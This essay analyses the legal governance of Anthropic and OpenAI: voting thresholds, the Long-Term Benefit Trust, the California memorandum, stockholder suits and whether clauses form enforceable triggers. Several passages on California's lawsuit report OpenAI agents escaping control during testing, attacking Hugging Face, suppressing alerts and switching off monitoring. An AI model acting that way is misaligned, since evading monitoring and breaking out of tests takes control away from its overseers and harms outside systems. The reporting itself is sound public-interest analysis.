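Suppose that Anthropic's stockholders had 100 votes between them, divided as in the second column below. The numbers are invented.

| Holders | Votes | Needed on the first route before November 2025 | Needed on the first route afterwards |
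| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 32 | More than 16 | 24 |
| Series A investors | 12 | More than 6 | 6 |
| Other preferred investors | 36 | More than 18 | 27 |
| Employees and other common stockholders | 20 | None | None |
| Total | 100 | Just over 40 | 57 |

In this company, the second route would now take 85 votes. The founders alone could block it, as could any group with more than 15 votes. But the first route would take only 57 votes, none of which would have to come from employees. Before November 2025, little more than 40 votes from the right holders would have been enough. The 85% figure therefore overstates the rule's strength, which came from the need for several groups with different interests to agree and from the founders' power to refuse every time.

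A change to the Trust's powers needed approval from at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholders' vote. On a board of five, that means four directors. The Trust was entitled to elect three of the five, so at least two of its choices would have had to support the change. On a board of seven, with four seats for the Trust, 75% means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's. The AI Lab Watch blogger thought this would give the Trust "tons of protection" against amendments.

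The blogger read one clause to mean that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while the Class T stock existed, and that only the Trust could decide to convert that stock into something else. On that reading, no stockholder vote, however large, could remove those powers, and the voting threshold would serve little purpose. The blogger called the reading crazy and suspected a misunderstanding.

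The special threshold applied to the Class T terms and to the rule on amendments. The blogger does not report that it also covered the purpose clause, which Anthropic has already reworded once. Directors chosen by the Trust could still refuse to propose a new purpose, but if they proposed one, an ordinary majority of stockholders might be enough to approve it.

### What changed before the listing

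The September 2026 certificate kept the Trust's veto over converting its own Class T stock into ordinary shares. According to loops, the conversion also required a supermajority of several other classes. The certificate gave the other stockholders no power to override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such power had to be in the trust agreement.

That fits the "failsafe" provisions Anthropic has described since 2023, which let very large majorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues presented the failsafe as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. The trust agreement is the natural place for it. Stockholders who amended that agreement could change the rules for the trustees who hold the Class T share, such as how they are chosen, without changing the share or its right to elect most of the directors. New trustees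 could then elect new directors, and the 75% board vote that protects the certificate would not be needed.

When a certificate takes a definition from another contract, people who can amend that contract may be able to change whose votes count. loops noticed that the September certificate took its definition of "founders" from a separate voting agreement and implied that the Trust was a party to it. loops also raised the possibility that the voting agreement required the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic filed a stockholders' agreement in October, in addition to the trust agreement, according to Rijo.

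The listing made the 2024 formula obsolete. Companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and a rule that counts Series A votes separately serves no purpose once no Series A shares remain. Anthropic replaced the old balance between founders and investors with one between the founders, the employees and the Trust.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote is far larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million Class N shares are about 5% of Anthropic. By those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

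An amendment that requires only a general majority therefore needs the support of the board and the founders. The public's votes matter only if most of the founders can't agree, and even then Dario Amodei would have some extra influence. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that let Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the employees' Class E stock as carrying votes on "specified protections". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Both descriptions are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

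For example, the trustees might elect two new directors to stop the release of a model, and six of the seven founders might think this is a mistake. The founders control the Class F share, but their 50.1% does not let them remove the Trust's directors, because only the Trust votes on those seats. They can instead ask the employees to approve a change to the Trust. If the employees vote it down, the Trust's directors stay and the model remains unreleased. If the required majority of employees supports it, the founders prevail over the trustees, regardless of public opinion.

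Without a role for the employees, the founders would have to persuade investors. If Anthropic had kept the old 85% route and counted the Class F votes in it, the founders would have needed another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9% that belong to Class A. That is about 70% of all Class A votes, and many small investors never vote. The employees' class has fewer and better-informed voters, and the founders already talk to them every day.

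### Changing OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has no equivalent of the failsafe. Its investors cannot vote to end the nonprofit's control, however many of them agree. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written consent to change the protected terms of its certificate.

The weakness is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board. If they voted as PBC directors to loosen the mission-only clause, they would then decide, as directors of a charity, whether to consent, without having to persuade anyone outside the PBC's board. Their duties differ in the two roles, and a director who took the charity role seriously might well vote differently in it.

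The California memorandum requires the company to give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice of any change on a specified list. This requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, but three weeks is enough time for the office's lawyers to read a draft, ask for explanations and threaten to object. A company that expects such questions may decide not to propose the change.

The rule for changing the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is looser. OpenAI must give advance notice, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance. OpenAI could argue that a letter the evening before was enough, and the attorney general would reply that notice has to come early enough to be useful. The attorney general could add that the 21 days the parties chose elsewhere suggests what they considered a sensible period, while OpenAI could answer that it shows the drafters knew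 how to set a period when they wanted one.

The missing number would matter more for a change that weakened the committee's power than for one that abolished it. Under paragraph 11, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so OpenAI could not abolish that power merely by announcing it in advance. But the nonprofit's board might leave the power formally intact and, on short notice, require a unanimous vote to use it. Three of the committee's members are also directors of the PBC, and under that rule a single member's refusal to halt a release would allow it to go ahead.

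The two sides can agree to end the memorandum at any time, but neither can end it alone. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw if the terms become burdensome, and a new attorney general who disliked the deal could not cancel it. Voters elect the attorneys general of both California and Delaware, so the officials who consider a future request may not be the ones who negotiated the terms in 2025, and may have different priorities.

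### What a stock market listing does to these terms

A company usually rewrites its certificate of incorporation when it lists its shares, and that is the easiest time to change who holds power. Anthropic used its listing to create the Class F and Class E stock. Its board and stockholders had to agree, but no public official had to judge whether the new arrangement was good for safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

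If OpenAI rewrites its certificate in the same way, the nonprofit will have to consent to any change in the protected terms, and California will get 21 days' notice of any listed change. Investors may press for such changes because OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, and some investors will pay less for shares for that reason. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants" and that he would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding it hard to list at a reasonable price, asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

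OpenAI could reasonably argue that the nonprofit's shares pay for its charitable work, and that a low share price costs the charity billions. The attorneys general would have to weigh that money against a safeguard whose value can't be measured until it is needed. OpenAI got most of what it wanted in 2025 by making concessions, and it might offer more.

Listing also makes a quiet change like xAI's much harder. A listed American company must normally disclose an amendment to its certificate or bylaws within four business days, unless it already described the change to stockholders before a vote. If Anthropic gave up its PBC status now, the change would become public within a week. The trust agreement isn't part of the certificate or bylaws, but an important change to the Trust's powers would be hard to keep out of Anthropic's securities filings for long.

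Publicity does not make directors more willing to accept a loss for the public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that "the real test" comes when that benefit becomes costly. A private company can delay a model without much comment, but when a listed company does so, its share price falls the same afternoon and employees who own shares lose money too. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which made a founder's 240 million shares worth about $20 billion.

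### Should investors be able to overrule the guardians?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks somebody should be able to. His paper with Reiter takes its title from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states sold pension-fund investments in Unilever in protest. Unilever got round the decision by selling the Israeli business to a local company, and the Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever.

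The people who made the decision did not bear most of its cost, and the owners who did could not dismiss them. Fried and Reiter see the same danger in an AI company, where a mistaken veto could ruin the business and leave the field to less careful rivals. They prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because, as Fortune explains, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. This gives the company a remedy if the trustees turn out to be foolish, though Fried and Reiter don't claim that it removes the tension between mission and profit.

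There is good reason to want an override, because a body that chooses its own successors, as the Trust does, can drift for decades without anyone outside being able to correct it. A high threshold also keeps investors from using the override whenever quarterly results are disappointing. And investors who know the override exists may be willing to put money into a company that takes safety seriously, which it needs to compete.

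But stockholders are most likely to agree with one another when the Trust is most needed. Suppose its directors hold back a model worth $200 billion because they fear it could help somebody start a pandemic. Nearly every stockholder would lose money, while most of the people at risk would own no shares. An 85% vote against the trustees would then mostly reflect stockholders' financial losses and would be weak evidence that the decision was wrong. Trustees who expected to lose such a vote might avoid a justified fight, so the override could deter them without ever being used.

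Before the listing, a hostile fund might have acquired enough votes to help remove the Trust, put in managers who cared only for profit, and sold its stake when the price rose. In 2024 Anthropic required separate majorities of founders and investors, which was a sensible defence because money alone could not buy the founders' consent. The Class F share is a stronger defence while it lasts.

Evidence on how entrenched control affects investors gives Fried's side mixed support at best. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock, where insiders usually kept control, beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the insiders in such companies are mostly founders with fortunes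 in the stock. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, and Fried objects specifically to guardians who lose nothing when they are wrong.

The listing has also weakened his case for Anthropic. Fortune described the paper's view in June 2026, before the founders had their special share. On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors can no longer use the override on their own, so a pension fund that thinks the trustees are ruining the company would need management to agree.

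That makes the Trust less independent of the people it is supposed to check. The founders may judge a dangerous model better than a pension fund would, and employees may be more cautious than investors, since many joined because they worried about AI. But both groups have spent years building the models that the Trust might want to stop. When OpenAI's staff revolted against their board in 2023, a share sale that would have made many of them rich was pending, and it is impossible to know how much that mattered to them.

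Anthropic could have made overriding the Trust slow as well as difficult. If removing the Trust took two votes a year apart, stockholders could still remove trustees who had strayed from their purpose, but not in time to save a particular launch.

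## Who could take a breach to court, and what could the court order?

Stockholders, holders of special shares and state attorneys general can each sue over parts of these documents, but most members of the public can't. The attorneys general have been the most active so far. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though under laws that apply to any business.

### Stockholders and the $2 million rule

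Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the three interests in section 365 only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $30 billion. That is about 340 million shares by the share counts Lichtenberg reports, so even a founder with 240 million could not have sued alone before the listing. Since 19 November 2026, a $2 million stake has been enough to sue. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Forty people with $50,000 each could bring the case together.

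OpenAI's PBC has not listed its shares, so its stockholders must still hold the full 2%. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. If that stake is still about 26% of the company, 2% is worth around $15 billion.

A lower threshold also helps stockholders who want less caution. Section 365 protects stockholders' financial interests too, so a hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue because the board had delayed a profitable model.

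Either kind of plaintiff would have to show that a balancing decision failed section 365's lenient test. Under that test, owning company stock is not a conflict of interest unless it would be one in an ordinary company. A founder with $20 billion in Anthropic shares could therefore vote to release a lucrative model and normally keep the statute's protection.

Most of these suits would be derivative, meaning the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The plaintiff must have owned shares when the board made the decision, so an activist can't buy shares after a bad release and sue over it. The plaintiff must also first ask the board to bring the case, or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially.

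Directors who lost in court would probably pay no damages, but the Court of Chancery could still issue orders, such as one blocking a release until the board had considered the people the model might harm. The directors could then consider those people and approve the same release.

Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, and no court appears to have decided since whether a board struck the balance properly. The first judge to do so would have little to rely on beyond the statute's wording and cases about ordinary companies.

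### Other claims a stockholder could bring

Shareholders need no minimum stake to bring an oversight claim. Under a line of Delaware cases that began in 1996 with Caremark, a health-care company, directors act disloyally if they make no attempt to monitor a central risk, or if they know of serious warnings and deliberately ignore them. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar suit against Boeing's directors, over two crashes of the 737 Max, led to a $237.5 million settlement in 2021, in which Boeing also agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience.

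Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, so a plaintiff could not easily argue that either had no system for overseeing safety. The plaintiff would have to prove that the directors knew of a danger and chose to do nothing. There is no public evidence that any OpenAI director heard about the agents' misbehaviour before July 2026. The company must also have suffered a loss, such as a fine. If a dangerous model harmed only outsiders, the stockholders could recover nothing.

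A stockholder might also try to enforce OpenAI's mission-only clause, but it's unclear whether that would require 2% of the shares. The stockholder would argue that a single share is enough, because section 367's 2% requirement covers only suits about balancing and this clause forbids directors from balancing anything on safety issues. OpenAI could answer that the requirement still applies, because the clause opens by presenting its rule as the outcome of a balance.

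Few shareholders want a company to ignore their financial interests, so one willing to bring this suit may be hard to find. But directors who knowingly weighed revenue in a safety decision would have a weak defense. Delaware judges treat a deliberate breach of a known duty as bad faith, so these directors could owe damages.

Anthropic's listing also exposed it to claims under federal securities law. People who bought shares issued under its prospectus can seek damages from the company if the prospectus contained an important false statement. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A false account of the Trust's independence could qualify. But the law compensates investors only for a fall in the share price, so a reckless release that raised the price would give them no claim.

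### What the Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit could enforce

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a stockholder, but it holds one share with no economic rights. The Trust falls far short of both thresholds in section 367, so it could not sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty unless it joined with other stockholders.

The Trust could enforce the rights attached to its own share. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trustees had elected, the trustees could use a fast procedure under Delaware law to ask the Court of Chancery to rule on who the lawful directors were. If the company was about to sell control without giving notice, a judge could delay the sale, but the trustees would first have to learn of it from someone else.

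Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms against the trustees. They have a financial reason to complain about trustees who are too cautious, but much less reason to complain about ones who are too relaxed.

OpenAI's nonprofit is far better placed. Its stake is above the 2% threshold, and it can replace the PBC's directors without going to court. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum also lists six things the PBC may not do without the nonprofit's written approval, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares that vote for directors. If the PBC did one of them without that approval, the nonprofit could ask the Court of Chancery to declare the action invalid.

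OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, can't sue in its own name, so its approval right depends on the nonprofit's willingness to enforce its contract with the PBC. If the committee refused to approve a model and the PBC released it anyway, the nonprofit could ask a judge to order the PBC to withdraw it. That would be a reasonable request, because money would not undo the danger, and the nonprofit's shares might even have gained value from the release.

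The nonprofit's board would normally decide whether to sue. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine directors who sit on both that board and the PBC's. They would be voting on whether to sue a company they help run, perhaps over a release they had approved. The nonprofit could instead dismiss the PBC's directors, but the nine would then be voting on their own dismissal.

The board may have given the committee power to sue in the nonprofit's name, perhaps in the unpublished written consent of September 2024.

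Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two nonprofit-only directors, could not easily sue by themselves. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court decided that being a director does not entitle a person to sue on the company's behalf. The case concerned a business, but a judge might well apply it to a charity. As directors, they can inspect the nonprofit's records and could take what they found to an attorney general.

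### How California could enforce its memorandum

The PBC is not a party to the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) published, though the business knew the terms. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the nonprofit's subsidiaries, signed on the nonprofit's behalf, which does not make OpenAI OpCo a party.

If the PBC ignored a commitment, California would have a contract claim against the nonprofit, not the PBC. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, so it would have difficulty arguing that the PBC's conduct was beyond its control. It could argue, however, that some paragraphs only describe what the PBC would do and do not guarantee it.

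The memorandum calls its commitments "Representations", which helps that argument. In contract law, a representation is a statement that persuades the other side to agree, while a covenant is a promise to do something. Damages are a usual remedy for both. The other usual remedy is cancelling the deal if a representation was false, or an order to keep the promise if a covenant was broken. OpenAI could claim that its representations were accurate when it completed the recapitalization in October 2025, and that it did not promise to keep them accurate for ever.

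That reading fits poorly with the rest of the text. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the numbered paragraphs, and many of those concern future actions, such as publishing an annual report and meeting with the attorney general's office every quarter, which make no sense as a description of one day in October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta also called the terms "concessions" that his office had secured. A judge would probably treat most of the paragraphs as promises.

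The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms, and California would struggle to prove that it had lost money because, for example, the PBC's directors had considered revenue. The state's best remedy would be an order from the San Francisco Superior Court, the forum named in paragraph 24. Anyone who disobeyed the order could be fined for contempt.

California courts order someone to keep a promise only if its terms are certain enough to show what that person must do. Some of OpenAI's commitments easily meet that test. A judge could order the nonprofit to have the PBC's annual report published by a certain date, or to keep the SSC's chair off the PBC's board. An order to "consider only the Mission" would be much harder to enforce, because the judge would have to find out what the directors had been thinking.

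Under paragraph 20, the nonprofit pays for outside experts to help the attorney general review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. These provisions apply only to the listed changes of control, mission, share rights and headquarters. The memorandum does not provide paid experts to help the attorney general investigate whether the SSC does its job.

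In theory, a court could cancel the recapitalization. Under paragraph 22, Bonta agreed not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any important facts. If he learned that OpenAI had hidden something serious, he could argue that his promise no longer held. But Microsoft, employees and other investors have since held or traded shares in the new company for more than a year, and a judge would be reluctant to undo those holdings and trades.

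The terms do not affect either party's rights in other litigation, and in paragraph 28 Attorney General Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

### Delaware's statement, and charity law in both states

Delaware's document is less like a contract than California's. Its title, Statement of No Objection, describes a decision by the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and the Delaware Department of Justice said she had secured OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing it. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Delaware could argue that OpenAI had made a promise in return for the decision, or that Jennings could now reconsider the decision. OpenAI could more easily dispute that it had entered a binding contract than it could in California.

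The weaker form may not matter much, because both attorneys general had power over the nonprofit before they signed anything. They can investigate a charity, demand its records and sue directors who misuse its assets or abandon its purpose. A court can block a transaction, make directors repay losses their misconduct caused the charity and, in a serious case, remove them.

An attorney general could use these powers to influence the PBC through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit's directors refused to enforce the SSC's approval right because they wanted the revenue from a model, they would breach their duty to the mission. The attorney general could then ask a judge to order them to enforce the right. That would take at least two disputed steps, and the judge would still give honest directors a good deal of leeway.

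Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery, under section 284 of the state's corporation law, to revoke the certificate of a corporation that has abused its powers. This power covers Anthropic as well. A judge seems very unlikely to close a company worth more than a trillion dollars over one unsafe release, but the threat might have some effect if a company repeatedly broke the law and ignored milder orders.

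No stockholder or beneficiary can make an attorney general use any of these powers. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, asking him to check whether the nonprofit was keeping its commitments under the memorandum. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI went public, but Bonta did not have to act on either request.

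### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $44 million, tried to enforce its mission himself by suing in federal court in 2024. He argued, among other things, that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether Musk had standing (the right to bring a particular claim). She thought he probably lacked it for most of his claims. She called the claim about his donations a "toss-up" because no contract or gift agreement recorded any restriction on the money.

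Musk wanted California's support and had named Bonta in the case. In early 2025, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally stops people from suing a state in federal court without its consent (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). His office later declined to join Musk as a plaintiff. Musk replied that the office seemed to have misunderstood his complaint (Eslinger, *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI*, 2025).

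The October 2025 agreements did not end Musk's case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. He was right that the agreements could not extinguish Musk's claims. The California memorandum applies only to its two parties.

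Two claims reached the jury in spring 2026: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that should in fairness be returned). In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. Musk said he would appeal.

The result therefore depended on when Musk sued. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the case left donors' rights uncertain. A donor who had a written agreement and sued promptly would be in a stronger position than Musk was. Someone who had given OpenAI nothing would still need an attorney general to act for them.

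### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. He then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its title, neither of which is a charity law. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. The introduction bases the case on OpenAI's tests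 and its public statements about safety, and does not invoke the memorandum.

That was probably a sensible choice. Under the memorandum, Bonta would have had to sue the nonprofit over the PBC's conduct, defend his reading of "Representations" and identify a promise that the break-in violated. The laws he chose apply to the PBC directly and don't require him to prove what any director was thinking.

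In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. He also alleges that the company misled people by claiming to run such tests under strict control, and he accuses it of failing to follow its own internal policies. If a company falsely tells the public that it follows its policies, California can treat the statement as a fraudulent business practice.

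The state claims that the danger continues. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

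He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

With two named defendants, the penalty comes to $5,000 per violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 lost-control incidents counts as one violation, the total is $400,000. If each of the 17,000 actions that agents took against Hugging Face counts, it is $85 million. If OpenAI misled a million people and each person counts, it is $5 billion. California judges have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce large penalties. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on the number of communications.

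Suing the nonprofit for penalties would be a little awkward for Bonta, because any penalty it paid would reduce the charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

A court's orders could matter more than any payment. A judge could require OpenAI to keep dangerous tests off the internet, monitor them continuously or let an outside inspector check its systems. A judge could also forbid a type of test until OpenAI met such conditions. California courts have broadly interpreted their power to end a nuisance. In a case over lead paint, a court ordered three companies to pay for removing the paint from homes, and they eventually settled for $305 million.

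To win such an order, Bonta will have to show that the danger persists. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July, but Bonta can cite the other incidents and OpenAI's own report in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

OpenAI replied publicly that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the technical and independent reports it had published and said that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other careful companies have had similar failures, that may help OpenAI argue that it behaved reasonably. The reply is a much weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it was watching its own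 tests.

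## Does any of these texts contain a trigger a court could apply?

No known clause in these documents requires Anthropic or OpenAI to stop developing or releasing a model because the model has become dangerous. Several clauses contain triggers that a court could apply, but those triggers require someone to send a notice or change a board's membership. A court would have a much firmer basis for a ruling if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered a halt and the company ignored it.

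### A test with four parts

A clause works as a trigger if it has all of these:

1. A condition that a judge can find met or unmet on the evidence.
2. A duty that follows from the condition, without anyone making a fresh choice.
3. An identified person or body that owes the duty.
4. A stated act that this person must perform or stop.

Suppose a ferry company has the rule "If the harbour gauge shows wind above 50 knots, the captain shall not leave port." To apply it, a judge needs only the gauge's log and the time of departure. If the condition were "dangerous weather", the judge might have to weigh conflicting testimony from sailors. If the rule said the captain "may" stay in port, a captain who sailed would not break it. If it said "sailings shall cease", the captain and the owner could each claim that the other was responsible for cancelling. And if the captain only had to "take proper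 care", nobody could tell from the rule whether the ship had to stay in port.

A clause can matter a great deal without containing a trigger a court could apply. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect Anthropic directors is valuable even though it doesn't require anyone to stop anything.

### Judges can apply vague words

A court can apply a condition that has no number in it. Contracts to buy a company usually let the buyer back out if the target suffers a "material adverse effect" before the sale closes, and they rarely specify how bad the effect must be. In 2001 Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP, reasoning that the harm had to last for years and that a bad quarter or two was not enough. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2018) compared the court's approach to Justice Potter Stewart's remark that he might never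 be able to define obscenity but knew it when he saw it.

The Delaware Court of Chancery found a material adverse effect in 2018, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*. The German health-care company Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's performance soon "fell off a cliff", a phrase quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018). Its revenue for the year dropped by a quarter and its operating profit became a loss. The main cause was new competition, which hurt Akorn much more than its rivals. Fresenius also received anonymous letters about Akorn's product development, and investigators then found serious problems with its laboratory data.

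Vice Chancellor Laster decided that Fresenius could terminate its agreement to buy Akorn. The National Law Review lists three grounds. Akorn's assurances that it complied with regulations were untrue, and the violations were serious enough to be expected to cause a material adverse effect. Akorn had also broken its promise to keep running the business normally, and its performance had suffered a sudden, long-term fall. To judge how serious the regulatory problems were, Laster estimated their cost at about $900 million, or 21% of the company's agreed value.

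Reed Smith (2018), another law firm, stresses that the court did not set a bright-line test, so 21% is not a fixed threshold for later cases. According to Weinstein, Epstein and Soran (2018), in *Drafting Considerations from the MAC Decision*, this was the first time the court had found such an effect, and its opinion ran to 246 pages. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the decision that December.

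A court may therefore still be able to apply a vaguely worded clause if there is enough evidence. But *Akorn* is relevant only to the condition, because the contract already specified who could act and how, by allowing Fresenius to refuse to complete the purchase.

### Why "responsibly" is harder to apply

The purpose clause in Anthropic's certificate of September 2026 commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". To decide whether a release was responsible, a judge might need to weigh a small chance of a mass poisoning against faster drug discovery, and neither the company's accounts nor earlier cases would provide a common measure for the two. By contrast, Laster could compare Akorn's earnings in dollars with those of the year before, with its rivals' earnings and with the price Fresenius had agreed to pay.

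Courts apply similar words in negligence cases. Juries decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care after hearing other surgeons describe normal practice. A judge could likewise ask what careful AI developers do before a release, although there are few AI developers, their practices change quickly and they might all be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be less careful than it should be.

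If a court had to define "responsibly", it probably could, and the company's own statements might help. One goal in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that people can develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". A plaintiff could argue that releasing a model likely to cause such harms is irresponsible by Anthropic's own standard. But Anthropic wrote that standard and can revise it every year. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought the company had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

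The lenient test in section 365 is a bigger obstacle, because the judge would ask only whether any person of sound judgment could have approved the balance the directors struck, not whether the release was responsible. Even if a plaintiff won on that point, the clause contains no instruction to stop, test or report anything. Fresenius would have lost its case if its contract had only expressed a hope that Akorn would stay healthy.

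### The clauses, one by one

The conclusions below are based on the versions named in the table. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading. The notice clauses may read differently in the certificate it adopted for the listing. "Memorandum" means the California memorandum of 27 October 2025.

| Clause and version | Condition a judge can find? | Duty without a fresh choice? | Who owes it? | Stated act | Verdict |
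| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's purpose clause (September 2026 certificate) | No | No | Anthropic | None specific | Not a trigger |
| Anthropic's notice of a share transfer (2024 certificate) | Yes: 50% or more of the votes | Yes | Anthropic | Give the Trust five calendar days' notice | Trigger for notice |
| Anthropic's notice of a model transfer (September 2026 certificate) | Depends on how the certificate defines a "sufficiently capable" model | Yes | Anthropic | Notify the Trust | Trigger for notice, if the definition is objective |
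| OpenAI's mission-only clause (certificate of 28 October 2025) | Partly: a safety or security issue must arise | Yes, but only about reasons | The PBC's board | Consider only the mission | Rule about reasons |
| The SSC's power to halt releases (memorandum, paragraph 11) | None stated | No | Nobody, until the SSC acts | Halt a release | Discretionary power |
| The promise to stop and assist (OpenAI Charter, 2018) | Partly | No: details left to later agreements | "We" | Stop competing and start assisting | Not a trigger |
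| 21-day notice (memorandum, paragraph 19) | Yes: the nonprofit is about to consent to a listed change | Yes | The nonprofit | Give California written notice | Trigger for notice |
| Second-director deadline (memorandum, paragraph 14) | Yes: a year has passed | Yes | The nonprofit, by implication | Have a second director who serves only on its board | Trigger for a change to the board |

The clauses a court could apply concern votes, signatures, dates and board seats, which lawyers have long experience of describing exactly. Under paragraph 20 of the memorandum, a notice that reaches California's attorney general after 5 p.m. counts as arriving on the next business day. The memorandum is less exact about how dangerous a model must be before the SSC has to act.

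Even a simple trigger can leave room for argument. Paragraph 14 required that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. To meet this requirement, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, before the deadline. He counts if "current" means current at the deadline. If it means current when the parties signed, he doesn't, and OpenAI should have taken one of its existing directors off the PBC's board.

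Delaware's version, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) summarised it, requires only that at least two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the PBC's board. Christiano plainly meets that requirement. A California judge would probably accept him too, because his appointment provides the independence paragraph 14 was meant to secure.

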